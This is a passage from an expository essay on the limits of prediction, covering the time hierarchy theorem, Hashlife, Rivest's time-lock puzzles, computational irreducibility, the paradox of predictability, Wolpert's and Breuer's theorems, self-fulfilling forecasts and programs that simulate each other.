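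If the proof is correct, recomputing can also save memory on an ordinary laptop, but only for runs of limited length. At a billion steps per second, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, t^(4/5) passes 137 billion after about 23 hours, and for longer runs a simulator of this kind would need more memory than the laptop has.

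## Whether a forecast can arrive before the event

A predictor that saves memory by recomputing can correctly predict a trillion-step run, but its answer comes long after the target has stopped, too late to serve as a warning.

A predictor can finish before its target by running on faster hardware. Suppose an emulator spends ten steps on each step of its target. On a processor of the same speed, it takes ten times as long as the target, but on one a hundred times faster, it takes a tenth as long. A head start also works if the predictor has all the target's inputs in advance. Neither method reduces the number of steps the predictor needs. If two identical laptops start together, the predictor has to reach the answer in fewer steps than the target, and whether it can do so depends on the target.

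### The time hierarchy theorem

The diagonal argument that sets a minimum for a predictor's memory also sets a minimum for its running time. Suppose H correctly determines, for every program, whether that program halts within a trillion steps when given its own text. As before, D runs H and does the opposite of what H predicts, which takes a small number of steps, c, more than H takes.

When D runs on its own text, H is always wrong to answer "yes", because D then loops. The answer "no" is right only if H takes so long to give it that D stops after the deadline. H therefore needs more than a trillion minus c steps to be right about D.

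Only the predictor inside D is sure to fail on D, and a different predictor might forecast D quickly. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved in 1965, gives a single target that no fast predictor can forecast correctly on every input. Suppose a machine can count out a time limit of f(n) steps for inputs of length n. Then some yes-or-no problem can be solved in a constant multiple of f(n) × log f(n) steps, but not in any number of steps whose ratio to f(n) approaches zero as n grows.

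The logarithm arises because the target has to be able to simulate every possible predictor, including those with more tapes than it has, and this takes extra steps. Stearns and F. C. Hennie showed in 1966 that a two-tape machine can simulate t steps of a machine with any number of tapes in about t log t steps. If f(n) is a trillion, its base-two logarithm is about 40. Ignoring constants, the target may take 40 trillion steps to find an answer that no predictor can find in much less than one trillion, so a predictor might still be up to 40 times faster. For random-access machines, which are more like laptops, the gap is only a constant factor.

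The theorem therefore rules out a general method that predicts every machine substantially faster than it runs. It does not show how quickly a predictor can forecast a particular program, and many programs can be forecast faster than they run.

### Targets that allow a jump ahead

One shortcut works for any finite machine that receives no new input and has completed its loop. The three-bit machine with the 3n + 1 rule, started at 7, reaches 2 after three steps and then cycles through 2, 1 and 4. To find its state after 10^18 steps, a predictor subtracts the first three steps and divides by three, the length of the loop. The remainder is 1, so the machine is one step past 2, at 1. But a laptop may take far too long to complete its loop for this shortcut to be usable.

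A predictor can skip steps for some other machines even before they repeat a state. Suppose a machine multiplies its number by 3 at every step and keeps the last three digits. Starting from 1, its number after 13 steps is the last three digits of 3^13. A predictor can start with 3 and square repeatedly to get the numbers after 2, 4 and 8 steps, which are 9, 81 and 561 (the last three digits of 6,561). Since 13 = 8 + 4 + 1, it then multiplies 561 by 81 and the result by 3, keeping the last three digits each time, and gets 323.

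The same method works for any fixed multiplier and any modulus M, the number the machine divides by before keeping the remainder. Written in binary, 10^18 has 60 digits, 24 of which are 1s, so a forecast 10^18 steps ahead takes 59 squarings and about two dozen other multiplications. At a billion steps per second, the target would take 32 years to reach that step.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram similarly observes in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that the work of predicting repetitive and nested patterns t steps ahead is typically proportional to the number of digits in t, not to t itself.

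### Hashlife

Bill Gosper's Hashlife, an algorithm from the 1980s, uses repeated patterns in the target to find shortcuts. It is best known for simulating the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each live or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are.

A cell can affect only its immediate neighbours in one step, so an 8 × 8 block contains enough information to determine its central 4 × 4 block two steps later. Similarly, a block 1,024 cells wide determines its central 512 × 512 block 256 steps later. Hashlife stores each distinct block once, together with its future centre. To work out the future of a new block, it proceeds as follows:

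1. It divides the block into nine overlapping blocks of half the width.
2. It looks up the future centre of each one, or calculates it by the same method if it is not in the table.
3. It assembles the nine results into four overlapping blocks, again half as wide as the original.
4. It finds the future centres of those four and joins them together.

The second and fourth steps each cover half of the jump. If the same block appears again, anywhere on the grid or at any later time, its future is already in the table.

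In a very repetitive pattern, doubling the width of the blocks adds few new entries to the table but doubles the jump, so forty doublings make the jump about a trillion times longer. In a disordered pattern, large blocks rarely recur, so Hashlife fills its memory with results it never reuses and can be slower than ordinary simulation. Hashlife saves time by using more memory, the opposite of recomputing.

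The Game of Life is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation given a suitable starting pattern. A predictor can still jump far ahead from some starting patterns.

### Time-lock puzzles

A machine that squares its number at every step can be much harder to forecast than one that multiplies it by a fixed number. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, used such a machine to encrypt messages, such as a sealed auction bid or a diary, that nobody could read until a chosen time had passed. They needed a calculation in which each step depends on the one before, because a thousand computers could divide up a trial-and-error search for a key that would take one computer a year.

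The maker of the puzzle multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, and publishes the product n. The solver starts with a published number, squares it, keeps the remainder after division by n, and repeats this t times. The result reveals the key to the message. The Register's *Self-taught Belgian bloke cracks crypto conundrum that was supposed to be uncrackable* (2019) gives a small example with n = 253, a starting number of 2 and ten squarings. The remainders are 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and, finally, the answer, 71.

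The maker can take a shortcut by using the factors of 253, which are 11 and 23. Starting from 1, repeatedly doubling and keeping the remainder after division by 253 leads back to 1 after (11 − 1) × (23 − 1) = 220 doublings. Ten squarings produce 2^1,024, and 1,024 leaves a remainder of 144 when divided by 220, so 2^1,024 and 2^144 leave the same remainder when divided by 253. Since 144 = 128 + 16, the maker needs only the remainders for 2^128 and 2^16, which are 36 and 9. Their product is 324, which leaves a remainder of 71 when divided by 253.

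This saves little with ten squarings but an enormous amount with trillions. Working out (p − 1)(q − 1) from n alone is provably as hard as factoring n, and nobody knows a fast way to do either for large n on an ordinary computer. Rivest and colleagues wrote that repeated squaring seemed inherently sequential and that they knew of no obvious way to divide much of it among many computers, but they did not prove that a faster solution requires (p − 1)(q − 1). Two predictors with the same memory and speed can therefore take enormously different amounts of time if only one has the two primes.

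Ronald Rivest set a large puzzle of this kind, LCS35, in 1999 for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. It was meant to take 35 years and required 79,685,186,856,218 squarings with a 2,048-bit modulus n. Anyone who knew the factors of n could have solved it with about 2,100 squarings.

In a 2019 talk, *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest explained how he chose the number of squarings. He estimated that a computer in 1999 could do 3,000 squarings per second and would take about 840 years to solve the puzzle. He assumed that computers would become 13 times faster by 2012 and another five times faster after that, and that the solver would keep moving to newer machines.

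Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved the puzzle on 15 April 2019. Rivest's slides, *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (2019), give the computing time as three years and three months, but MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* gives three and a half years. Fabrot's ordinary desktop processor must have averaged about 780,000 squarings per second. Another team, using a faster squaring method on a chip with reconfigurable circuits, ran at about 15 million per second and finished on 10 May after two months.

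Neither found a way to skip any squarings. The puzzle fixed their number but not how long they would take. Rivest told MIT CSAIL that the basic challenge of doing about 80 trillion squarings remained unbroken, but that the resources needed for each one had fallen much more than he had predicted.

### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its behaviour without "going through almost as many steps of computation" as the system itself. He claims that irreducibility is common in nature and in very simple programs.

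His main examples are elementary cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Under Rule 110, a cell becomes black if it or its right-hand neighbour is black, unless all three cells are black. Under Rule 30, a cell takes the opposite of its left-hand neighbour's colour if it or its right-hand neighbour is black, and otherwise copies its left-hand neighbour. Both can produce complicated patterns from simple starting rows.

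The word "almost" in the definition matters because Wolfram acknowledges that a new rule could always carry out several steps at once. A rule that does ten steps of Rule 110 at once has to look at 21 cells, so its table needs about two million entries instead of eight. The larger table may require as much effort as it saves.

Wolfram also argues that nothing can systematically outrun a universal system, because the system could emulate the faster predictor and would then have to outrun itself. This works only if the predictor's speedup is larger than the slowdown from emulating it. Suppose a predictor is 1,000 times faster than the universal system, and the system can emulate it with a tenfold slowdown. The system could then predict itself 100 times faster than it runs. Using the predictor on that prediction would give a further speedup, and this could not go on indefinitely. But if the predictor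 is only five times faster, the emulated version runs at half the system's own speed, so there is no contradiction. As with the time hierarchy theorem, the argument rules out large speedups for all starting states, but not a shortcut for some of them.

*P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (Neary and Woods, 2006) proves that predicting t steps of Rule 110 is P-complete, which means that the problem is in P and that a parallel computer can quickly translate every other problem in P into it. If a computer with many processors could predict t steps in about (log t)² steps of its own, or about 1,600 when t is a trillion, then every problem in P would have a similarly fast parallel solution. Most theorists doubt that every problem in P has one, but nobody has disproved it.

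P-completeness concerns only very large savings from parallel hardware, so smaller ones may still be possible. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* covers cellular automata that imitate fluid flow. A parallel computer can simulate t steps of these automata in about t steps. The paper shows that it cannot predict them in substantially fewer than √t steps unless a further unproved assumption about parallel computing is false. If the assumption holds, the fastest prediction of a trillion steps could take anywhere from about a million to about a trillion steps.

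*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), a machine-learning paper, overstates the evidence when it claims that, because Rule 110 can carry out any computation, finding a cell's colour after many steps requires simulating each step in sequence. An all-white row stays white for ever under Rule 110, so predicting it takes no simulation. The claim may be true for harder starting rows, but universality does not prove it.

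In a note on the Wolfram Science website, Wolfram strongly suspects that Rules 30 and 110 have no very fast parallel shortcut, but says there is no known way to establish this. He also describes a class of systems that look complex but have shortcuts, and suspects that such systems are very rare. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), he offered a prize for settling whether finding the nth cell in the centre column of Rule 30's pattern takes work at least proportional to n. Simulating the pattern up to that cell takes roughly n² cell updates, so proving that it does would not rule out a large saving.

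A system with no shortcut to its exact state may still have one to a rougher description. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and, for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, found a simpler rule that predicts some property of the blocks without error.

Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But if an observer divides the row into blocks of three cells and records only whether each block is entirely black, the record follows Rule 128, with each step of Rule 128 covering three steps of Rule 146. Under Rule 128, a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black at the previous step. Black regions therefore shrink from their edges at a constant rate, and a predictor can easily calculate when a given region will disappear.

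The savings for Rule 110 were much smaller. With blocks of six cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld could merge only two of the 64 possible blocks without losing information that mattered later. They could also forecast that certain patterns would never appear after the start, which is correct but not very informative. Rule 30 was among the 16 rules for which every attempt failed, although they suspected this was due to limited computing power.

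### Proofs that a machine cannot outrun itself

Some published arguments aim to show directly that a machine cannot predict itself in time. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* (Calude, Campbell and colleagues, 1994) gives one, in response to the physicist Roger Penrose's suggestion that a person in a computable, deterministic universe could calculate their next action and then do something else.

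Calude and colleagues concluded that every universal predictor is too slow for some tasks. They argued by contradiction, supposing that a universal computer U could predict every computer, itself included, faster than that computer runs. For any program on any computer, U would then have a program that gives the same output in less time. But at least one of U's programs for a given output is the fastest, and applying the supposition to that program produces an even faster one, which is a contradiction.

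The proof is valid but shows very little. It requires U to be faster in every case, and the contradiction comes only from targets that are already as fast as possible. Any program with the right output also counts as a prediction, even one that just contains the answer. If a target calculates for a trillion steps and then prints 0, a program that prints 0 immediately meets the requirement, although nobody may know in advance that it is the right program. The time hierarchy theorem is much stronger because it requires a single method to give the right answer for infinitely many inputs.

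Calude and colleagues illustrate their result with short programs that run for an extremely long time. The largest number that a program of at most n characters can print grows faster than any computable function of n. The time needed to write out its digits does too, both for the program that prints it and for any predictor that tries to state it. This difficulty comes from the length of the answer, so it would not prevent a quick forecast of a single bit.

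*Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain* (Sung, 2026) claims in its central lemma that any machine that correctly decides whether a program halts within T steps needs at least T + 1 steps itself. In the worst case, the program halts exactly at step T. Sung argues that the decider can find the program's state at that step only by following all T steps, and then needs one more to give its answer. Because the recursion theorem allows a program to work with its own text, Sung applies the lemma to machines that examine themselves and concludes that no machine limited to T steps can decide whether it will halt within T steps.

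The proof assumes what it is supposed to show, that there is no shortcut. Sung justifies this by saying that the program is arbitrary, so no facts about its structure can help. But the decider has the program's text and can use any structure it finds there. If the program counts down from a billion and stops, the decider can calculate the stopping time from that number without counting. The lemma also fails for self-prediction. A program that prints "I halt within 1,000 steps" and stops after 30 has predicted its own halting correctly without running for 1,001 steps.

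If one decider must be right about every program, the argument with H and D shows that it needs more than T − c steps for at least one program, however it works. This result is close to Sung's, but does not apply to a machine that has to answer only for itself.

Sung then describes a sequence of machines with longer and longer time limits, each able to settle one more step than the last. The complete record of whether the target has halted by each step appears only in the limit of this sequence, which no machine with a fixed time limit reaches. Sung defines a machine with time limit T as one whose observations cover only steps 0 to T − 1, which excludes any machine that could jump ahead, so these results do not supply the missing proof.

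## Targets that react to the forecast, and machines that predict each other

A forecast that is ready in time can still fail if the target receives it. Suppose a small box has a screen and a slot for entering a digit. An hour before noon, someone enters a 0 or a 1 as a forecast of what the screen will show at noon, and the box then shows the other digit.

| Forecast entered | Digit on the screen | Is the forecast right? |
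|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 0 | no |

The table covers both possible forecasts, so no predictor can enter a correct one, whatever its memory, speed or information about the box. The box needs only one bit of memory, to hold the forecast until noon, and its whole program in Python is `print(1 - int(input()))`. Even a 16-gigabyte laptop therefore can't enter a correct forecast for this one-bit machine.

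An observer who keeps her forecast to herself can be right every time. If she sees somebody enter a 0, she writes down 1. The person at the slot can do the same in a private notebook. Once he has decided to enter a 0, he knows that the screen will show 1, but if he enters that 1 instead, the screen will show 0. A predictor can therefore have the right answer in its memory and still be unable to announce it without making it wrong.

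The set-up needs a deadline for the forecast. Without one, the predictor could wait until the box's circuits no longer had time to react, then enter the digit already on its way to the screen. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) sets the deadline well before the event, because a forecast that comes too late for any reaction hardly counts as a prediction.

Most targets don't react enough to matter. Rummens and Cuypers point out that calculating Jupiter's orbit has some gravitational effect on Jupiter, but an astronomer can ignore it. Ismael's *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019) contrasts the tides in New Zealand with elections, where forecasts affect who turns out to vote, and with the stock market, where traders act on one another's predictions.

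### The debate over the paradox of predictability

Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability. In a deterministic world, this morning's state and the laws of nature fix what the screen will show at noon. A predictor that knew both should be able to work out the digit, yet any predictor that has to enter its forecast will get it wrong.

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even a machine obeying classical, deterministic physics could not fully predict its own future. Rummens and Cuypers find three arguments in his paper. One is that a machine cannot describe its own act of describing, and another is that it cannot contain enough information about itself. These two closely resemble the regress and counting arguments.

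Popper's other argument uses Kurt Gödel's theorem that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper argued that if a machine will later have to answer whether all the information it then holds is consistent, it cannot predict whether it will be able to answer. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build a machine that prints an error message whenever it receives a mathematical question. That machine could easily predict the error message.

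Donald MacKay, who worked on the theory of information and the brain, gave a different argument in 1960. Suppose a scientist has a complete description of a woman's brain and calculates that she will order tea. The calculation assumes that she has not heard the forecast. If she hears and believes it, her brain changes state and the calculation no longer applies. The scientist could instead produce a forecast that would be correct if she believed it, but that forecast might be wrong if she did not. MacKay concluded that there is no forecast she would be right to believe and wrong to disbelieve, so her choice remains "logically indeterminate" until she makes it.

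MacKay's conclusion depends on an unusual idea of truth. As Rummens and Cuypers explain, he counted a forecast as true only if it would stay true whether or not the person heard it and believed it. But hearing a forecast can itself affect what the person does. The sentence "she will hear the forecast, disbelieve it and order coffee" can be true, and the scientist can know it, even if telling her would make it false.

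In 1965, Michael Scriven gave a version in which the target is not told the forecast. The target has the same information and computing power as the predictor, so it works out the forecast for itself and does the opposite. Scriven concluded that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable, even in a deterministic world.

David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed both calculations could finish. Suppose the predictor has to follow the target's whole calculation and then needs one more minute to write down the result, while the target has to follow the predictor's whole calculation and then needs one more minute to act on it. Each must then calculate for at least a minute longer than the other, which is impossible, so at least one of them runs out of time. If the target runs out of time, the predictor may be right.

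Rummens and Cuypers object that speed has nothing to do with the paradox, and they treat Scriven's version as essentially the same as the one with an announced forecast. But the difference matters here, because Scriven's target has to calculate something about its predictor and can run out of time. The box calculates nothing about its predictor, so Lewis and Richardson's reply does not apply to it.

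### Why the paradox does not refute determinism

Rummens and Cuypers use a few equations to show where the difficulty arises. Let U₀ be the state of the world in the morning, P the forecast entered in the slot, and A the digit on the screen. In a deterministic world, U₀ fixes both:

P = g(U₀) and A = h(U₀).

An observer outside this world, who has no effect on it, can always make a forecast P* that equals A, because nothing else restricts P*. A predictor inside the world needs P = A, but the laws have already fixed both P and A, and the two may differ. With the contrary box they always differ, because A is the opposite of P.

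Everything in this story is determined. If the predictor enters a 0 whenever it finds no consistent answer, the screen will show 1, and anyone who knows the predictor's program, including the predictor itself, can work this out in advance. No box could contradict the outside observer either. Since P* equals A, the box would have to show a digit different from the one it shows to do so.

The morning's state can determine an event even if nothing in the world can announce it beforehand. Scriven overlooked this when he claimed that the available information implies either a false prediction or none at all. The information implies the right digit, but the predictor cannot enter that digit without changing the outcome. This gives no reason to doubt that the outcome follows from earlier events.

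It also gives little support to free will. A computer programmed to do the opposite of any forecast it receives is as hard to predict, when told the forecast, as a person who behaves the same way, and nobody thinks this makes the computer free. Conversely, Rummens and Cuypers point out that a man can freely choose to help his neighbour repair a shed even if someone correctly predicts that he will. They suggest only that people have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over the forecasts they hear. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) goes further and argues that the paradox has no implications for the nature of determinism or the predictability of deterministic systems.

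Ismael also defends determinism, partly by arguing that nothing inside a world could know enough to predict everything in it. However many past events a predictor knows about, it could always have missed the influence of another object, so it would also need to know that its list was complete. Relativity adds a second obstacle, because what happens here one second from now can depend on events up to 300,000 kilometres away, and light from the most distant of them won't arrive until then.

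Both points are correct, but the contrary box does not depend on either. Even if the predictor were sealed in a room with the box and given every relevant fact, it would still fail at the slot. Ismael's other explanation is more useful here. The forecast is one of the causes of the event, so the predictor first has to predict its own forecast, and each time it settles on one, it has to change it.

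Victor Gijsbers proposed in 2021 that the root of the paradox is undecidability, and gave an example in which the predictor cannot settle the question. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, accepts the example but denies that all cases are like it. With the contrary box, the predictor can calculate that the screen will show 1 and store this forecast in its memory. The stored forecast is physical and correct, but the predictor cannot reveal it. Rummens seems to be right about the box, but even a secret forecast fails for the program D in the halting proof.

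### Wolpert's theorems on prediction

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved several theorems about devices that predict, observe or remember. He describes a device by its set-up and its final yes-or-no answer. A device can infer a fact if, for each possible value of that fact, some set-up guarantees a correct answer to the question "is this the value?". If the fact has only two values, as another device's answer does, the questions are "is it yes?" and "is it no?".

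The definition allows a device to be infinitely fast and more powerful than any Turing machine. The device can even have the right answer in its set-up, and it can give its answer after the event.

Even so, Wolpert's *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems Part II* proves that "no physical computer is predictable to itself". The proof uses a single question, "will your answer to this question be no?" If the computer answers "yes", its answer is not "no", so "yes" is wrong. If it answers "no", its answer is "no", so it should have said "yes". Since both answers are wrong, no set-up can guarantee a correct one.

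The theorem is narrower than it sounds, because it shows only that the computer cannot correctly answer every question about its own answers. The computer cannot be wrong about "Will your answer be yes?", because either answer makes itself true. It may also be able to predict many other facts about itself, such as how much memory it will be using in an hour.

Wolpert's *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems Part I* considers two computers that are given questions about each other. The first must predict whether the second will answer "yes", and the second must predict whether the first will answer "no". For both to be right, their answers would have to be the same and also opposite, so at least one computer is wrong. This holds even if the computers never exchange a signal, because the proof uses only the questions and the answers.

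*Physical limits of inference* gives an example with a grid. Every square contains a purple arrow and a yellow arrow, each pointing up or down, and one square represents what actually happens. Setting up the purple computer fixes that square's row, and setting up the yellow computer fixes its column. Each computer's answer is the arrow of its own color in that square.

To predict the yellow computer, the purple one needs a row where the two arrows always agree, to answer "is yellow up?", and another where they always differ, to answer "is yellow down?". To predict the purple computer, the yellow one needs two such columns. But purple's row of agreeing arrows would cross yellow's column of differing arrows, and the arrows in the square where they cross would have to both agree and differ. So although one computer can predict the other, they cannot predict each other.

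The proof assumes that any set-up of one computer can occur together with any set-up of the other. Wolpert calls such computers distinguishable. If setting up one computer restricts how the other can be set up, each may be able to predict the other. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) includes a related theorem that does not need this assumption. It concerns a stronger kind of prediction, in which one computer can force the other into any set-up and still infer the other's answer. The theorem states that no two computers can predict each other in this way.

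If all combinations of set-ups are possible, no group of computers, however large, can form a ring in which each predicts the next and the last predicts the first. At most one computer in such a group can predict all the others. Two computers that give yes-or-no answers also can't both be reliably wrong about each other, because reversing their answers would make both reliably right.

Wolpert concludes that, in a limited sense, Laplace was wrong to think that enough knowledge would let someone predict the future without error. He also describes the result as showing that no computer can process information faster than the universe does. This second description is misleading because the theorem does not depend on speed, and two computers that answer a week after the event fail in the same way. The theorem also does not rule out ordinary prediction. If one laptop is sorting a list and another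 is calculating digits of π, each may be able to predict the other's result. The problem arises only when each computer is asked about the other's answer.

### Breuer's theorem on self-measurement

Thomas Breuer proved in 1995 that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. For example, suppose the first two bits of a three-bit system make up a measuring device. The device is in state 01 whether the system is in state 010 or 011, so it shows the same reading for both.

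In the general proof, the device is only part of the system, so at least two states of the whole system must include the same device state. The device's reading is part of that state, so it is the same in both cases. If the reading identified one of the two system states, it would be wrong when the system was in the other.

With finite memory, the pigeonhole principle leads to the same conclusion, but Breuer's proof also works for systems with infinitely many states, where counting fails. A machine with an endless tape can copy another endless tape onto every second square of its own, so a part can have room for a full description of the whole. But an accurate description of the present has to match the device's own state at that moment. This fixes the part of the description that covers the device, and leaves nothing in the device that could vary with the rest of the system.

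Breuer's result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether or not they behave randomly. It allows a second device outside the system to measure the first one and everything around it. It also allows a device to identify some states of the system it belongs to, or to record a past state, as the self-simulating program does.

### Announced forecasts that come true

The contrary box has only two possible outcomes and always produces the one that wasn't forecast. When a target reacts more gradually, as many do, a forecaster may be able to allow for the reaction. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved this in 1954, as did Herbert Simon in a separate paper on election forecasts that year.

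Suppose that some voters turn away from a candidate who seems likely to win. If a pollster announces that the candidate will get a share p of the vote, the actual share will be 0.8 − 0.5p. An announcement of 80% produces a result of 40%, and an announcement of 40% produces 60%. The pollster needs a p that produces itself:

p = 0.8 − 0.5p, so 1.5p = 0.8 and p ≈ 0.533.

If the pollster announces 53.3%, the candidate gets 53.3%. A value that a rule maps to itself is called a fixed point. The pollster could also find it before publishing anything, by working out the result of one possible announcement, treating that result as the next possible announcement, and repeating. Starting from 80, this gives 40, 60, 50, 55, 52.5 and so on, and the distance from the fixed point halves each time.

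A fixed point exists whenever the reaction is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast changes the result only slightly. The announced share and the resulting share both lie between 0 and 1, so the result cannot be below an announcement of 0 or above an announcement of 1. As the announcement rises smoothly from 0 to 1, the two must therefore be equal at some point. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same conclusion for forecasts of several quantities at once, such as the shares of five parties.

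Without continuity, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose that a candidate gets 60% of the vote if the forecast is at most 50%, and 40% if it is higher. Every forecast up to 50% is then too low, and every higher forecast is too high. Votes also come in whole numbers, so a continuous reaction is an idealisation. In an electorate of a thousand, the continuous rule in the earlier example would give the candidate 533 or 534 votes after a forecast of 53.3%, which is close enough for a pollster but may not be exact.

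The pollster must also know how voters will react, and existence proofs don't supply this knowledge. There may also be more than one fixed point. Suppose a newspaper predicts that a share p of a bank's customers will withdraw their money, and the share who then do so is 3p² − 2p³. Forecasts of 0, 50% and 100% all come true. A newspaper that chooses between forecasting 0 and 100% is deciding whether the bank survives, so its perfect accuracy is little evidence of skill.

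Rummens and Cuypers describe an extreme case, a "fatalist" mechanism that always does whatever is forecast, so every forecast of it is right. They also discuss Alvin Goldman's idea of a complete book about a person's life, which the person could read without making any of it false. Such a book is also a fixed point, and they accept that it is possible, but only if everything the reader does in response happens to match it.

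The contrary box has a fixed point only if the forecast is a probability and the box contains a random element. Suppose the slot accepts a probability p that the screen will show 1, and the box then shows 1 with probability 1 − p. The only consistent forecast is p = 1 − p, which gives one half. That forecast is correct, but it predicts the digit no better than a coin toss. If the box has no random element, and shows 0 when p is at least one half and 1 otherwise, its output jumps from 1 to 0 at one half, and no forecast is correct, including one half.

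### Two programs that simulate each other

The pollster predicts voters who react but do not predict the pollster. When two programs predict each other, finding a consistent forecast is harder, even if each has the other's complete text. (Predicting an opponent whose program is unknown is a separate problem.)

Suppose program A runs program B to find out what B will print, then prints the same digit, and B does the same with A. A starts to run B, which starts to run A, and so on. Unlike the self-simulating program, each program needs an answer from the next one before it can print anything, so neither ever prints. If each level takes a kilobyte, a 16-gigabyte laptop runs out of memory after about 17 million levels.

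A and B could consistently both print 0 or both print 1, but the programs have no way to reach either outcome. If B instead prints the opposite of what it finds A will print, no pair of definite outputs is consistent.

#### Stopping at random

In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld published a simple way to end the regress. Each program gives a fixed answer with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and uses the result. With ε = 0.05, the chain of simulations has 20 levels on average, because each level has a one-in-twenty chance of being the last.

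Oesterheld used this in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each player submits a program that can read the other program's text. Oesterheld's program cooperates at once with probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. If both players submit this program, every chain of simulations ends in one that cooperates, and each level above copies that move, so both players always cooperate. If ε is 1/20, the program defects 19 times in 20 against a program that always defects.

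No fixed amount of memory is enough for every run, but memory is rarely a problem. About one run in 170 goes beyond 100 levels, and a machine with room for 1,000 levels would run out about once in 2 × 10²² runs.

Time can be a greater problem. If each program runs the other directly, 20 levels take about 20 times as long as one. But if each level has to emulate the next with a tenfold slowdown, each further level takes ten times as long and is only 5% less likely to be reached. Every run still ends with probability one, but the rare long runs make the average running time infinite.

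The method also depends on each program running only one simulation. With three players, a program may need to simulate both of the others. If ε = 0.05, each program then starts 1.9 further simulations on average, so their number tends to grow. If the simulations make their random choices independently, the whole calculation has only about a 5% chance of ever ending. It is sure to end only if ε is at least one half, but the programs would then ignore each other at least half the time.

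Programs that stop at random are still subject to Wolpert's theorem. Say program A is written to match B's output, and B is written to print the opposite of A's. Each run, including a simulated one, stops at random with probability ε = 0.05 and prints 1. A then prints 1 about 53% of the time and B about 50%. Both programs finish, but A's simulation of B makes different random choices from the real B, so A matches B only about half the time. If both programs are instead written to match each other, they always print 1, so both predictions are correct.

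#### Reflective oracles

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed another solution in 2015, which avoids running the other program. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a certain kind of question in one step. A program could ask their reflective oracle whether some program, which may itself use the oracle, prints 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is higher than p and "no" if it is lower. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with whatever probabilities keep its answers consistent.

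The oracle can handle the contrary box because it is allowed to answer at random. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will print 1 with probability greater than one half, then prints 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Always answering "yes" would be wrong because the program would never print 1, and always answering "no" would be wrong because the program would always print 1. But if the oracle gives each answer half the time, the program prints 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle may give either answer.

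Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano used a fixed-point theorem to prove that an oracle can do this for all programs at once, with further freedom in how it answers about programs that may never print anything. They also showed that if players use the oracle to predict one another and each chooses the best action available, they play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. For example, if one player tries to match the other's digit and the other tries to avoid a match, both choose 0 and 1 with equal probability.

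However, no program can do what a reflective oracle does. Suppose a program could calculate, even roughly, the probability that the oracle answers "yes" to any given question. Another program could then use it to estimate the probability of "yes" to the question "will this program print 1 with probability greater than one half?", and print 0 if the estimate was above one half and 1 otherwise. If it prints 1, the oracle must always answer "yes", so the estimate should have been above one half and the program should have printed 0. If it prints 0, the oracle must always answer "no", so the program should have printed 1. The oracle's random answers avoid this contradiction only if programs can receive them but cannot calculate their probabilities.

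Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein proved in 2016 that some reflective oracles are limit computable, meaning that for any question, a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right probability. There is no general way to tell when the series has settled, so nobody can rely on any particular guess. Leike and colleagues used such an oracle to describe agents that learn about one another, where each agent's hypotheses include other agents as complex as itself.

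For finite machines, the difficulty becomes one of size. If a finite collection of programs always stop within a fixed time and can make only a limited set of queries about one another, a large enough computer can calculate consistent answers to every query by searching for a fixed point. But this computer, like a halting decider and for the same reason, must be outside the collection and have more memory or more time than the programs in it.

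## Predicting a machine known only by its outputs

So far the predictor has had the target's program and starting state. A code-breaker, or a game player facing an unfamiliar opponent, usually has neither and sees only the target's outputs. The predictor must then first infer how the target works, which can take far more memory than the target uses.

### Experiments on a closed box

In 1956, Edward Moore asked what an experimenter could learn about a machine by pressing its buttons and watching its outputs. The problem is easier when the experimenter has the machine's table of steps and lacks only its starting state. This table describes a box with four states, two buttons and a lamp.

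| State | Lamp | After button 0 | After button 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dark | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | dark | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | dark | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | lit | 2 | 2 |

No two of these states are equivalent. For example, button 0 lights the lamp from state 1 but not from state 2. Yet if the box starts in state 1, no experiment on it can show that it did. Pressing 0 first moves it to state 4, as it would have from state 3, so nothing that happens afterwards can show which of the two it started in. Pressing 1 first moves it to state 3, as it would have from state 2, so those two starting states can't be told apart either. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* describes Moore's proof that such machines exist and compares it to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, because pressing a button to answer one question about the past makes another unanswerable.

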